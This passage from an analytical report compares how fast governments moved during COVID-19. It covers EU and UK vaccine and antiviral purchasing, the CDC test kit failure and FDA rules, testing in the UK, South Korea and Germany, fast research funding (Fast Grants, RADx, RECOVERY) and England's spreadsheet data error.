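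Better contracts might not have solved the EU's whole problem. Janssen also delivered only a third of the doses it owed by the end of June 2021, even though the UK was not using its vaccine. As with masks, giving one buyer priority during a shortage makes others wait longer, so some of the UK's speed came from delaying its neighbours' supplies.

Authority still explains part of the difference. A team with ministers' backing could negotiate priority clauses and pay for factories before it had trial results. But the team also needed to know what could go wrong in vaccine production, and it benefited from Oxford's research and existing factories.

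### The case for buying together

Unlike the UK, the EU had to supply 27 countries of very different size and wealth. The Commission argued that a joint purchase would spread the risks and bring economies of scale. Buying together also kept member states from competing with each other for doses. The four Alliance countries had already begun buying on their own, and smaller countries would probably have had to wait behind them.

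By the end of 2021, companies had delivered almost 952 million doses to member states, which had fully vaccinated 80% of adults. Extra deliveries from Pfizer-BioNTech made up for the shortfall from AstraZeneca and Janssen. On this record, the joint purchase worked, but several months too late for people who caught the virus in early 2021.

The claim that the EU also paid lower prices is harder to support. The European Court of Auditors calculated an average of about €15 a dose for the EU, compared with about £10 (less than €12 at 2021 exchange rates) for the UK. But the averages cover different products and periods. The EU figure includes a very large order of Pfizer-BioNTech doses for 2022 and 2023, while more than a fifth of the UK's doses came from AstraZeneca, which sold its vaccine at cost. The EU may therefore have paid less for a particular vaccine and still had the higher average.

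The EU's negotiators secured better terms in later contracts. Four of these included discounts for late deliveries, and two of the 2021 contracts promised the EU priority from 2022, with penalties if the company broke the promise. But the auditors criticized the Commission for never comparing its methods with those of other buyers, and recommended that it test its system in exercises before the next emergency.

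The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, bypassed the EU's usual negotiators in the early stages of its biggest vaccine contract, negotiating directly with Pfizer-BioNTech in March 2021. She had provisional terms by 9 April, and the Commission signed on 19 May for 900 million doses, with an option on 900 million more. Her direct involvement may well have helped, although the vaccine was already known to work by then. It also made the deal harder to check. The auditors asked for records of the early talks and received none, and the European Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission handled a request for von der Leyen's text messages with Pfizer's chief executive.

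### Treatments under the same government

The UK's effort to buy treatments provides a second comparison, within one government. Clinically Vulnerable Families (2025), a group that represents people at high risk from COVID-19 and their households, argued in its closing statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the treatments programme was "slower, more bureaucratic, and more limited" than the vaccine programme.

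Antiviral drugs also had their own taskforce, but it had less power to spend than the vaccine one. Sajid Javid, who became health secretary in June 2021, told the Inquiry that vaccines had an "almost unlimited budget" while antivirals had no overall budget. He had to ask the Treasury to approve antiviral purchases, and its officials questioned his clinical case. Eddie Gray, who chaired the Antivirals Taskforce, described a struggle to get the right people to make funding decisions. This supports the authority view, because the same government gave both efforts a special team, but the teams had different powers to spend and moved at different speeds.

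The dispute over Evusheld, a long-acting antibody drug meant to protect people whose immune systems respond poorly to vaccines, complicates that conclusion. Bingham thought the Vaccine Taskforce's mandate covered these people, but the government declined to buy the drug in advance. She objected that ministers had backed vaccines before there was proof they worked, and Dix believed the real reason was cost. England's chief medical officer and his deputy cited the drug's short shelf life, the need for repeated doses and the availability of other protection. The drug also worked less well against later variants. Whoever was right, a strong mandate did not help once ministers and their advisers disagreed with the team.

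Timing is another possible explanation. Javid said that by June 2021 the government was paying less attention to anything but vaccines. Vaccines were already protecting most people, so officials had less reason to take a risk on another product. This fits the attention view, and it also means the two programmes faced different decisions. Not all treatments were slow. Hallett counts dexamethasone, an anti-inflammatory drug that a British trial found effective, among the successes of the pandemic, and cites an estimate that it had saved 22,000 lives in the UK by March 2021. The health service already knew how to use it, and nobody had to take a risk on an unproven product.

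Patients also had trouble getting antivirals after the government had bought them. They had to start treatment within about five days of falling ill, but Clinically Vulnerable Families said that some were passed between phone lines and doctors, and that some treatment units closed at weekends. The health service's figures indicated that it treated only about a quarter of the patients it assessed.

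According to the Treasury, 4.98 million antiviral doses costing more than £3 billion went unused because fewer people needed them than expected. The families' group blames the delivery system instead. Javid had wanted to buy far more than the government did, but with so many left over, a faster decision on a larger order would not by itself have got more patients treated.

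## Why testing stalled although the science was quick

Testing started even faster than the vaccines did. Christian Drosten's group at the Charité hospital in Berlin had designed a test by mid-January 2020, and the WHO published the design for other countries to use. British and American government scientists also had working tests that month. Yet by 8 March the US had tested only about 5,000 people, and on 12 March the UK stopped testing most people with symptoms unless they were in hospital.

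The standard method, PCR, copies a chosen stretch of the virus's genetic material in cycles. Each cycle roughly doubles the number of copies, and a fluorescent probe glows as they build up. Scientists can design a test on a computer once they have the genome, by choosing short pieces of DNA that match the new virus but not its relatives. But a country also needs swabs, chemicals, machines, trained staff, couriers and a way to send back the results if it wants to test a million people.

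### What went wrong with the CDC's kit

The CDC's test looked for three parts of one viral gene, called N1, N2 and N3, so that it would still work if one part mutated. The N1 and N3 components each had a fault that could make the test glow when there was no virus in the tube. According to the agency's internal investigation, *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*, synthetic viral material contaminated the N1 component while the bulk supplies were in a research laboratory for quality checks. The N3 component had a design flaw that let two of its DNA pieces stick to each other and produce a signal by themselves.

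The sequence of events was:

- **Mid-January 2020:** The CDC began developing the kit.
- **4 February:** The health secretary declared that the emergency justified the use of unapproved tests, and the FDA authorized the CDC's kit the same day.
- **6 February:** A CDC scientist making a final check found that the kit could fail up to a third of the time. The CDC sent it out anyway, by NPR's account, which the trade publication G2 Intelligence summarizes.
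- **8 February:** State laboratories began to report false signals when they checked their kits.
- **12 February:** The CDC acknowledged the problem publicly.
- **26 February:** The CDC and the FDA let laboratories leave out N3.

State laboratories' checks caught the fault before many patients could receive misleading results. But most of those laboratories then had no test to use and had to send samples to the CDC in Atlanta.

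Leaving out N3 was a simple remedy. *US CDC Real-Time Reverse Transcription PCR Panel* reports that the CDC later looked back at 2,437 specimens and found that N1 and N2 alone gave the same positive and negative results as all three components. Only one specimen would have been inconclusive. The CDC had far fewer results in mid-February, and laboratories with contaminated N1 needed new supplies anyway. Even so, the change required no new science, and it came 18 days after the first complaints.

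Reviewers have disagreed about whom to blame. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC’s Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) blamed weak controls over how the CDC developed the kit. An earlier internal summary had criticized the small laboratory that designed the test. BuzzFeed News, which obtained internal documents, questioned that criticism and described an underfunded, overworked team after decades of neglect by Congress, presidents and the agency's own leaders. These accounts are compatible, because an understaffed laboratory is more likely to skip checks.

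Even a perfect kit would not have produced mass testing. The CDC planned to send American laboratories about 200 kits, each enough to test 700 to 800 patients, for a total of at most 160,000. South Korea, with less than a sixth of the US population, had tested more people than that by 8 March. Working kits would have been very valuable in February because officials could have seen where the virus was spreading, but larger laboratories would still have had to take over for mass testing.

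### How an emergency declaration slowed other laboratories

Many American hospitals and universities could have made their own tests. In normal times, a certified laboratory could develop a test and use it on patients without asking the FDA, which said it had the power to regulate such tests but usually chose not to. The declaration of 4 February allowed the FDA to issue emergency authorizations, which were meant to bring products into use sooner. But the agency took the position that laboratories needed one for any COVID-19 test they had developed themselves, so they now had to get permission that they had not needed before.

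Applying to the FDA was slow for laboratories that had never dealt with the agency. Alex Greninger, a virologist at the University of Washington, emailed an application in February and learned that he also had to send a copy by post. Other rules held back research laboratories. The Seattle Flu Study, which was already collecting swabs from people with respiratory symptoms, lacked the certification required to report results to patients. Its scientists tested some samples anyway in late February and found a teenager who had the virus but had not travelled abroad.

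On 24 February the Association of Public Health Laboratories asked the FDA to let its members use their own tests. On 29 February the FDA relaxed its rules to let certified laboratories start testing once they had checked their own method and apply for authorization within 15 working days. On 16 March it gave manufacturers similar freedom and let states oversee their own laboratories.

The alternatives were good enough to use. *Comparative Performance of SARS-CoV-2 Detection Assays Using Seven Different Primer-Probe Sets* reports a trial of five of these designs on ten positive samples from Washington State. The CDC's N1 and N2 and one of the two Berlin designs detected the virus in all ten. N3 and the other Berlin design missed the same sample, which contained very little virus. That Berlin design also needed several more cycles than the others to detect the virus in the other nine.

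That difference partly supports the FDA's caution, because a test can look reasonable on paper and still miss cases. Antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, caused the agency more trouble. Starting in March, it let companies sell them without review. Many turned out to be unreliable, and the agency tightened the rules in May. But a certified laboratory that tests its own patients' samples is easier to trust than an unknown company that sells kits by the million, so the FDA could have treated the two differently from the start.

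In March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down an FDA rule that would have brought laboratories' own tests under routine regulation, on the ground that such tests are not medical devices. That reasoning would make it harder for the FDA to require authorization in the next emergency, and would also leave officials with less power to stop a bad test.

### A working British test with nowhere to run it

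The UK had no such problem with its first test. Public Health England (PHE), then England's public health agency, began testing in one laboratory and expanded to twelve across the UK from 10 February, with capacity for about 1,000 tests a day in England. Its capacity to trace contacts was even smaller. SAGE noted on 18 February that PHE could trace contacts for five new cases a week, and perhaps 50 with changes.

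The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report*, published on 19 November 2026, covers January 2020 to June 2022. According to Hits Radio, it attributes the halt in community testing in March 2020 to a lack of coordinated laboratory capacity, and finds that the halt left ministers with little information on how fast the virus was spreading and what symptoms it caused.

Coordination mattered because Britain had many hospital, university and commercial laboratories outside PHE's network. The Francis Crick Institute, a research centre in London, converted some of its laboratories within weeks and was testing hospital staff and patients by early April. No British rule like the FDA's had stopped it from starting in February, but it lacked a plan for who would send it samples, supply its chemicals and return its results.

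Officials had some warning, because in 2016 the government had rehearsed a MERS outbreak in Exercise Alice, and one lesson was that testing would need to expand. Ben Dyson of the health department accepted this in evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), but pointed out that MERS is less infectious and that nobody at the exercise had imagined testing on an industrial scale. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that PHE was good at the science but that running a huge testing system with thousands of staff required a different capability. He denied that resources were the problem, although other evidence to the Inquiry was that PHE had never had the resources to scale up. Hallett is more critical of ministers, saying that all four governments came to see that flawed planning had left them with an inadequate testing system but still did not take the necessary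 steps, which made a national lockdown more likely.

On 2 April Hancock promised 100,000 tests a day by the end of the month, about ten times the number then. The government and its commercial and university partners set up three large "Lighthouse" laboratories in Milton Keynes, Cheshire and Glasgow, partly with machines and staff borrowed from research institutes, and all three were running by the end of April. On 1 May Hancock announced that the country had carried out 122,347 tests the day before. That total included about 40,000 kits that the programme had posted to homes and other sites but that no laboratory had yet processed. Without them the figure was about 82,000, and the daily total soon fell back below 100,000.

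The target still had an effect. Laboratories were doing several times as many tests at the end of April as at the beginning, as the attention view predicts. But planning for the Lighthouse laboratories had started in March, so the target cannot explain the whole increase. The target also gave officials a reason to count tests in whatever way produced the largest number.

Johnson, the prime minister, then turned to a new body. Dido Harding, a former telecoms executive, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that he called her on 5 May and asked her to lead what became NHS Test and Trace. She understood the job as operational, to rapidly expand testing and contact tracing into a service for the whole population. The service opened on 28 May.

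NHS Test and Trace doesn't fit the authority view well. The prime minister personally asked Harding to take the job, as he did Bingham, and Harding had far more money. Laboratory capacity grew enormously, to about 500,000 tests a day by the end of October. But when schools reopened in September, demand exceeded supply, and the booking system sent some people a hundred miles or more for a test. In mid-October only about 15% of people tested in person got their result within 24 hours, which Johnson had promised for everyone by the end of June. A new organization with money and a mandate could build what was missing, but this took most of a year, while the virus was already spreading.

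Some limits were technical. Until summer 2020 there were no consistently effective lateral flow tests, which give a result in about half an hour without a laboratory, according to a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). The programme cost £15.7 billion in the financial year 2021–22, according to the same statement, and about £13.5 billion the year before, according to the National Audit Office. The two years together cost well over £25 billion.

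Much of the benefit of testing depended on people staying at home after a positive result, and the Inquiry found that those who had to isolate received too little financial and practical help. In March 2021 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found no clear evidence that the programme had been effective overall. Testing may still have had an effect, but it is hard to separate from the effects of lockdowns and vaccines.

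Shortages continued to shape policy after the spring. Wales did not introduce routine testing of people without symptoms in care homes until 16 May 2020, the last UK nation to do so. According to McNicholls Vale (2026), in *Covid group receive “most disappointing report to date”*, the Welsh government has said the scientific evidence was insufficient, but bereaved families say the Inquiry's report points instead to a lack of resources and preparation. They also object that it contains little analysis of Welsh decisions and no recommendations specifically for Wales.

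### South Korea and Germany

In 2015 a traveller brought MERS to South Korea, where it infected 186 people and killed 38. Testing had depended on too few laboratories, and afterwards the government created a procedure for authorizing tests in an emergency, strengthened its powers to trace contacts, and built up links between the public health agency, private laboratories and manufacturers. In December 2019 officials rehearsed their response to an outbreak of an unknown coronavirus.

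When the real emergency came, officials followed this procedure, meeting with companies on 27 January and approving the first test a week later. The public health agency shared its testing method, several companies made kits from it, and laboratory doctors checked that private laboratories could use them properly. By late February, when a large outbreak began in Daegu, dozens of laboratories were ready. Hospitals added drive-through sites, where staff could take swabs quickly without bringing possibly infected people indoors.

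South Korea also required laboratories to use an authorized test, so that requirement was at most part of the American problem. South Korean officials had invited many suppliers to apply for authorization before the country needed their tests, while the FDA started with one authorized kit and had no quick way to add others when it failed.

Germany did less central planning. The Charité published its method, and a small Berlin company, TIB Molbiol, was already making kits in January. Private, hospital and university laboratories could use their own tests without waiting for a national regulator. From the end of February health insurers paid for any test a doctor thought necessary, which gave the laboratories a reason to start. By mid-April well over a hundred of them had a combined capacity of more than 100,000 tests a day, the level Hancock was still trying to reach.

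The table gives approximate tests per 1,000 people. The US figures come from the volunteer COVID Tracking Project, and the rest come from counts that national authorities published at the time.

| Country | By 8 March 2020 | By 29 March | By 26 April | When the country had about 7,000 confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 3.6 | 7.6 | 12 | 3.6 (8 March) |
| Germany | 1.5 | 11 | 30 | At least 3 (17 March) |
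| UK | 0.35 | 1.9 | 10 | 1.3 (23 March) |
| US | 0.02 | 2.5 | 16 | 0.2 (18 March) |

The counts are not strictly comparable. For example, the British figures for March are for people tested, while the German ones are for tests done. But such differences are much too small to explain the early gaps. The last column adjusts for when the epidemic reached each country. Even then, South Korea had tested about 18 times as many people per head as the US at the same stage.

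Testing totals from late April are a poor guide to how well testing had gone, because a country that missed its early cases would need far more tests later. By 29 March, South Korea had carried out about 40 tests for each confirmed case, compared with about six in the UK and the US. The US had overtaken South Korea in testing by late April, but by then South Korea had few new infections and no longer needed so many tests.

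### Which explanation fits

A single point of failure explains why the US lost most of February, but not why the UK ran out of testing capacity, since PHE's test worked.

One faulty kit held up testing across the whole US because rules blocked substitutes. The FDA changed its policy 21 days after the first complaints, long enough for unchecked infections to grow 128-fold if they doubled every three days. About 5,000 people had been tested by 8 March, and more than 800,000 by the end of the month. Testing could hardly have grown that fast if the country had lacked laboratories. However, some of the growth came from automated machines that the FDA authorized in mid-March, and shortages of swabs and chemicals soon became the main constraint. RADx, a federal programme that funded new kinds of test, began only at the end of April.

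The UK was short of laboratories that were connected to a national system and ready to handle large numbers of samples. Its testing increased only about fivefold over the same three weeks, although no regulator was holding laboratories back.

The comparison suggests that the main cause differed between the US, where substitutes were blocked, and the UK, which had too little connected capacity. Both countries relied at first on a public health agency that was good at designing tests but had never had to run them in large numbers, and neither had arranged for other laboratories to join in. South Korea had made those arrangements in advance, and Germany had many laboratories that could start without them. Four countries are too few to prove the point, and many of South Korea's early cases belonged to one religious group, which made them easier to find. But the British and German records add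 to the evidence against a pure task view, and the order in which the four countries expanded testing favours the preparation view.

The Inquiry now wants a single UK-wide system for testing, tracing and isolation. Local public health directors welcome the plan, provided that councils and community groups help develop it and local teams get detailed data, down to postcode level (De Souza, 2026, *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7*). The American failure suggests that the system should also avoid depending on one test, because a contaminated batch could then stop testing in all four nations at once. A single system can coordinate samples, supplies and results without relying on one test or owning every laboratory.

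## Funding and running research quickly

In spring 2020, some scientists had ideas for easing the shortage of COVID tests, such as replacing scarce swabs with saliva samples, but they needed money to try them. The NIH, the main public funder of medical research in the US, typically takes 200 to 600 days to decide on a grant. A few other funding programs decided in days or weeks. Lighter review could explain their speed, but it could also have let weak projects through.

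### Fast Grants

Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen founded Fast Grants in early April 2020, according to InfluenceWatch. The founders later wrote in the online magazine Future that leading virologists were still waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing grants on the new virus. Fast Grants opened about ten days after the founders had the idea. It was based at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that already ran a quick grants programme in other fields.

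The application form took less than half an hour to complete. Only scientists who ran their own research programme and were already working on COVID-19 could apply. Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money* reports that they could ask for $10,000 to $500,000 for work that might help within six months. The founders promised a decision within 48 hours and the money a few days later. Recipients could spend it on any COVID-19 research, but they had to publish their results openly as preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed).

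Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers, read the applications. At least three reviewed each funded project, but strong support from one or two was enough. The founders worried more about missing important work than about looking silly, which fits the loss view.

The Fast Grants founders expected a few hundred applications and received 4,000 in the first week. The first round of decisions met the 48-hour promise, but later rounds took up to two weeks. During 2020 the scheme raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants from over 6,000 applications. The founders estimate that each reviewer worked perhaps 20 to 40 hours in total, which comes to four to eight minutes of reviewing per application.

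The founders later surveyed the recipients, and 81 replied. Of these, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. This is weak evidence because the sample was small, people tend to speak well of those who fund them, and nobody asked the rejected applicants how their projects had fared. The founders concede that most recipients might eventually have found the money elsewhere. They guess that some important work happened about six months sooner, but they do not think they affected the vaccine timeline.

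The saliva test was one of the successes. A Yale team that had failed to get timely money from its own School of Public Health showed that saliva could work as well as swabs from deep in the nose. In June 2021 the founders reported that a common generic drug, apparently the antidepressant fluvoxamine, might cut hospital admissions by about 40%, but the published estimate was closer to a third, and later American trials found no clear benefit.

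Few of the American drug trials that Fast Grants funded took place, mainly because university ethics boards were slow to approve them. Even when a funder decides quickly, the research still has to wait for other institutions' decisions.

### RADx

The NIH could also move quickly. RADx Tech, its programme for new COVID-19 tests, launched on 29 April 2020, according to Schachter and Parrish (2021), in *RADx Tech*. It offered up to $500 million in its first round and selected projects in four steps:

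1. Eight experts in business, medicine and research funding read every application, usually within one working day. They sent about a fifth of them forward.
2. Each surviving applicant spent one to two weeks in a "deep dive" with a team from the diagnostics industry, who checked its claims and helped to improve its plan. The applicant received $25,000 for its time.
3. A panel of 19, including the original eight, discussed the findings and advised the NIH whether to continue.
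4. Successful projects received money in stages, along with help with laboratory checks, regulation and manufacturing.

*The RADx Tech Deep Dive and Work Package 1 Process* (Dempsey, Tessier and colleagues, 2021) describes how applicants with little commercial experience often overestimated their progress. The deep-dive teams were responsible for the whole portfolio, so they could recommend stopping a project without counting it as their own failure.

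Tessier, Dempsey and colleagues (2021), who helped to run RADx Tech, calculate in *RADx Tech Viability and Steering Panels* that an application took 35 days on average to reach a final funding decision, compared with about six months for the NIH's ordinary small-business grants. The gap is large, though the comparison slightly overstates it, because the six months run to the expected award date and the 35 days only to the decision.

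RADx was fast even though its experts learned far more about each serious candidate than an ordinary panel would. The application form required less information, but some of the experts worked more than 40 hours a week. They saved time by reading applications as they arrived and by asking applicants questions directly instead of waiting for a revised proposal. Each deep dive cost about $40,000, including the applicant's $25,000. The first 138 cost about $5.5 million, or roughly 1% of the money on offer, and 60 of those projects received further funding.

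The programme eventually assessed 1,042 proposals, funded 68 projects for early development and 50 for authorization and production, and yielded 55 authorized tests, according to NIH's *RADx Tech* (2024). The NIH also credits it with adding capacity for 7.8 billion tests and test products by April 2023, though this counts what companies could supply, not what people used. About half of the added capacity came from a later arrangement in which the NIH checked tests that companies already sold abroad, so that the FDA could authorize them within days. The US could have started these checks much earlier.

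RADx also missed its first target of making millions of easy-to-use tests available each week by the end of summer 2020. One test received authorization within ten weeks of the launch, but the supported companies weren't shipping more than 500,000 tests a day until about nine months after it.

Authorization gives some outside evidence that the projects were good, which Fast Grants mostly lacks. But some of the companies would have succeeded without help, and nobody has established how many. The programme also started with the advantage of an existing NIH-funded network for developing tests that give results on the spot. The Boston consortium that coordinated the network had spent over 20 years refining how it helped medical inventions reach the market. Experts were also easy to find, because many were retired or between jobs and eager to help.

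### RECOVERY and dexamethasone

RECOVERY, the British trial of treatments for hospital patients, began as a plan for a trial in China. Peter Horby, an infectious disease specialist at Oxford, applied for British public money in February 2020. By the time the funders agreed on 5 March, the virus was under control in China and spreading fast in the UK, so they asked him to consider moving the trial there. His colleague Martin Landray had a draft protocol by the next day. Chris Whitty endorsed the plan on 10 March, and the first patient joined on 19 March, according to the *Witness Statement of Professor Sir Peter Horby* (2024).

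The RECOVERY trial was simple enough to run on a busy ward. Researchers randomly assigned patients to usual care, with or without an added drug, and counted deaths in each group within 28 days. Staff filled in short electronic forms, and the researchers took much of the other information from health service records and death registers. The trial cost several hundred pounds per patient, compared with thousands in a typical trial. It enrolled 10,000 patients in two months and eventually ran in 177 hospital trusts, according to its website.

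Dexamethasone is a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades. On 9 March a group of government advisers, chaired by Horby, ranked steroids behind three other treatments for the trial. But RECOVERY could test several drugs at once, so it did not need the advisers to guess correctly. On 16 June, 89 days after the first patient joined, the team announced that dexamethasone saved lives (Lester, Sahin and Pasyar, 2020, *The use of dexamethasone in the treatment of COVID-19*). Hospitals began giving it to COVID-19 patients within hours.

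Dexamethasone reduced deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and by about a fifth among others who needed oxygen. It did not help patients who needed no oxygen. Calzetta, Aiello and colleagues (2021), in *Dexamethasone in Patients Hospitalized with COVID-19*, calculate that doctors prevented one death for every 8 ventilated patients they treated with the drug, and one for every 35 on oxygen alone.

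*Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* points out some weaknesses of the trial. The trial had no placebo, so doctors knew who was getting the drug, and usual care varied from place to place. Those flaws would matter more if the main outcome had been how well patients felt rather than death, which is much harder to misjudge.

Hallett cites estimates that 22,000 lives had been saved in Britain by March 2021 and 1 million worldwide. The British estimate, which Horby says came from NHS England, looks high. If the treatment saved one life per 35 patients, doctors would have had to treat 770,000 people to save that many. If it saved one per 8 patients on ventilators, they would have had to treat 176,000 of those patients. British hospitals had admitted fewer than half a million COVID-19 patients by then, many of them before the result came out, and only a minority needed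 a ventilator. But even a quarter of the estimate would be a remarkable return on a trial that started with a grant of £2.1 million.

### Why most trials gave no answer

A treatment that prevents one death in five or one in four is valuable but hard to detect. Suppose that a fraction *p* of patients die under usual care and a fraction *q* die with the drug. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a trial needs roughly

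*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

patients in each group. If the drug cuts deaths from 20% to 15%, that is about 900 per group, which agrees with the 906 given in *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations*.

Most trials were far smaller. *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic* counted 689 trials that researchers had planned or begun by 9 April 2020. The median trial aimed for 120 patients. With 60 in each group, the same drug would on average reduce deaths from 12 to 9, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. The survey found 110 trials of hydroxychloroquine alone. By early July, researchers had completed only 35 of the 689 trials, with 3,071 participants in total, less than a third as many as RECOVERY recruited in its first two months.

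Plenty of researchers were willing to run trials, and the trials for hospital patients aimed to recruit 155,571 people in total. That would have been enough for about 85 separate comparisons in larger shared trials, with 900 patients per group. But most researchers planned their own small trials, and many of them recruited too few patients. According to a survey cited in *External control arms*, 30% of the randomized trials from those first 100 days never began recruiting, and only 10% had reported results by mid-October.

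Fretheim (2021) argues in *COVID-19: underpowered randomised trials, or no randomised trials?* that small trials are worth running because reviewers can pool them later and the alternative is often no trial at all. This is a good argument for small trials of measures such as face masks, where a large enough trial may need more people than researchers can recruit. It is weaker for hospital drugs, because the patients could have joined a larger trial. When the WHO pooled seven steroid trials in September 2020, more than half of the patients came from RECOVERY.

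Doctors also gave many patients unproven drugs outside any trial. More than 100,000 Americans received plasma from people who had recovered, with no randomized control group. The RECOVERY trial later tested plasma in a comparison of 11,558 patients and found no benefit. In February 2020, the British government's advisers had recommended that doctors use unproven treatments only within trials, and that the trials be coordinated so they would not compete for patients.

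The British system mostly followed this advice. It was fast partly because it turned most trials away, giving priority to 101 of over 1,600 applications. But Nicholas White, a professor of tropical medicine, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that early-stage trials of new drugs were the weakest part of British research. Many were too small and too badly designed to show whether a drug worked, and there were probably too many committees.

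### Did faster review choose worse projects?

Reviewers who have a few minutes for each application may rely on reputation. Fast Grants did not score applicants' institutions, but a large share of its grants went to people at the top twenty universities. This was likely because its rules excluded anyone who wasn't already running COVID-19 research. Many of these scientists had received little or no money, though the founders had expected them to have plenty. Fast Grants therefore helped strong laboratories through a funding delay, but there is little evidence on whether it could find good scientists who were unknown.

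Research on ordinary grants suggests that longer review helps only up to a point. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that projects with better review scores produced more papers and citations. A year later Ferric Fang and colleagues reanalysed the best-scoring grants in the same data and found that scores poorly predicted which of these would be most productive. If they are right, a quick reading may be enough to identify a strong group, and spending weeks ranking the projects within it may add little. But both studies covered only funded projects, so they do not show which projects reviewers wrongly rejected.

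A better test would compare Fast Grants winners with applicants who only just missed out, or fund borderline applicants by lottery and compare those who won with those who lost. The scheme received over 6,000 applications, enough for either approach. Without such a comparison, we can say that Fast Grants funded some good work after very fast review, but not that its choices were as good as they would have been with slower review.

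The scheme was also small. Its $50 million was about a thousandth of the NIH's annual budget, and it funded about 4% of applicants. Picking a few obvious winners is easier than distributing most of a country's research money.

All these programmes depended on earlier, slower investment. RECOVERY used the health service's research nurses, shared records and national approval system. According to the Inquiry's report, as quoted on the RECOVERY trial website, the trial also drew on one of eight "hibernated" studies that public funders had commissioned after the 2009 flu pandemic and kept ready for the next one. By 30 January 2020 the leader of a steroid trial for pandemic flu was adapting it to the new virus. This strongly supports the preparation view.

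### What remains

RECOVERY later slowed down despite its preparation. In October 2021 its leaders began asking the health department for molnupiravir, an antiviral pill. By then officials had disbanded the panel that chose drugs for trials. They reconvened it, and on 13 December it recommended the pill, but the department refused to supply any. The department agreed only after Horby and Landray complained to Whitty. The first patient joined that part of the trial on 24 January 2022, 104 days after the first request. In March 2020, the whole trial had opened nine days after Whitty approved it. Only 923 patients took part in the molnupiravir study, too few to rule out a modest benefit. Horby blames complacency and fatigue. The trial's team and systems were already in place, so the attention view explains this delay better than the preparation view does.

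British funders then stood down most of the pandemic trial platforms and took back their unspent money. RECOVERY had to return what it had left, although Horby had asked to spend it on studying flu. The trial survived with support from Flu Lab, a private funder. By April 2026 it had recruited over 3,500 patients to test treatments for flu and pneumonia, so its staff and hospitals are still getting practice at running trials.

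The NIH has used the RADx method for other diseases. VentureWell's *RADx® Programs* credits it with the first rapid hepatitis C test to win FDA approval and a more accessible test for mpox. Fast Grants did not become a permanent public scheme, but others have tried similar ideas. Lang (2024) reports in *Small, Fast Grants at the National Science Foundation* that his foundation's programme had made 250 grants in three years. Collison and Patrick Hsu, a bioengineer who worked with him on Fast Grants, helped found the Arc Institute in California, which gives scientists long-term funding without requiring them to apply for each project.

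## Slow data and slow guidance

RECOVERY could follow its patients through health service records and death registers that already worked. Most officials had no data as good for tracking the epidemic. The tax authorities held recent payroll returns for almost every employee, but health departments had no comparable record of who was infected, which hospital beds were free or how much protective equipment staff were using.

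### From the laboratory to the national total

*UK Covid-19 pandemic surveillance was weeks out of date* reports the Inquiry's finding that some British cases took up to three weeks to reach the national database in early 2020. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist on SAGE, told the Inquiry that the cases registered on a given day might reflect infections from two weeks earlier. If infections were doubling every three days, the true number would have been about 25 times the registered number, even if laboratories had found every case. Laboratories were finding very few cases, and Edmunds's team was already estimating hundreds or thousands of new infections a day.

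By the autumn England had a single national route for test results, while the US still had thousands of local ones.

| Stage | England, autumn 2020 | US, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory to health agency | Daily electronic reports to PHE | Electronic feed, fax, phone, email or post to a state or local health department |
| Preparing the record | PHE loaded files from commercial laboratories into Excel | Staff retyped faxes, removed duplicates and looked for missing phone numbers |
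| Contact tracing | PHE passed cases to NHS Test and Trace | Usually the state or local health department |
| National total | PHE's daily dashboard | CDC staff combined reports from states with figures from their websites |

The English route was fairly quick when it worked. Tracers typically finished with an infected person's case three days after the person's test.

The American delays came mostly at the second stage. Sarah Kliff and Margot Sanger-Katz reported in the *New York Times* in July 2020 that Houston's health department was receiving large numbers of faxed results, and that Washington State had brought in the National Guard to help type in results. Faxes were still in use partly because they satisfied American privacy rules. Most laboratories that regularly dealt with health departments already sent results electronically, but mass testing brought in many that had never done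 so. Contact tracers could do little with a result that lacked an address or phone number, though it could still count towards the total.

The EU had similar trouble because its disease control agency depends on data from national governments. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU’s initial contribution to the public health response to COVID-19* found problems with the timeliness, quality and completeness of that data.

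### England's spreadsheet error

Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, England's system left out 15,841 positive cases, or 15% to 20% of the total. PHE was using XLS, an Excel file format that Microsoft had replaced as the standard in 2007. An XLS sheet can hold 65,536 rows, while the newer format holds more than a million. BBC News reported that each test result took up several rows, so a file was full after about 1,400 cases. Cases beyond that never reached the dashboard or the contact tracers.

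The people affected still received their results and the usual advice to isolate. But nobody from NHS Test and Trace asked them whom they had met, so an estimated 48,000 recent contacts did not get a timely warning.

PHE found the error on the night of 2 October. England's published figures had averaged 4,853 new cases a day over the previous week. They jumped to 21,140 on 4 October as officials added the missing cases, and averaged 11,814 over the following week. Ministers had therefore seen fairly flat case figures for a week while infections were rising quickly.

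### How much harm did the error do?

The error had delayed tracing much more in some places than in others, apparently by chance. Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, used this as a natural experiment. They worked out how many cases had reached the tracers late in each of 315 areas by comparing the date of each swab with the date the case first appeared in archived copies of the official data. Using data from 6 July to 1 November, they then compared how areas with many late cases and areas with few changed from before the error to after it, as Navarrete's COBOL study did for its own event.

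Areas with more delayed cases went on to have more infections and deaths. Depending on the version of the model, the error was associated with 126,836 to 185,188 additional cases (23% to 33% of all cases in the period after it) and 1,521 to 2,049 additional deaths. The result held when Fetzer and Graeber controlled for more than 50 characteristics of each area, and when they compared only areas whose epidemics had been following similar paths. They still warned against taking the size of the effect at face value, because infections spread between areas and do not grow linearly.
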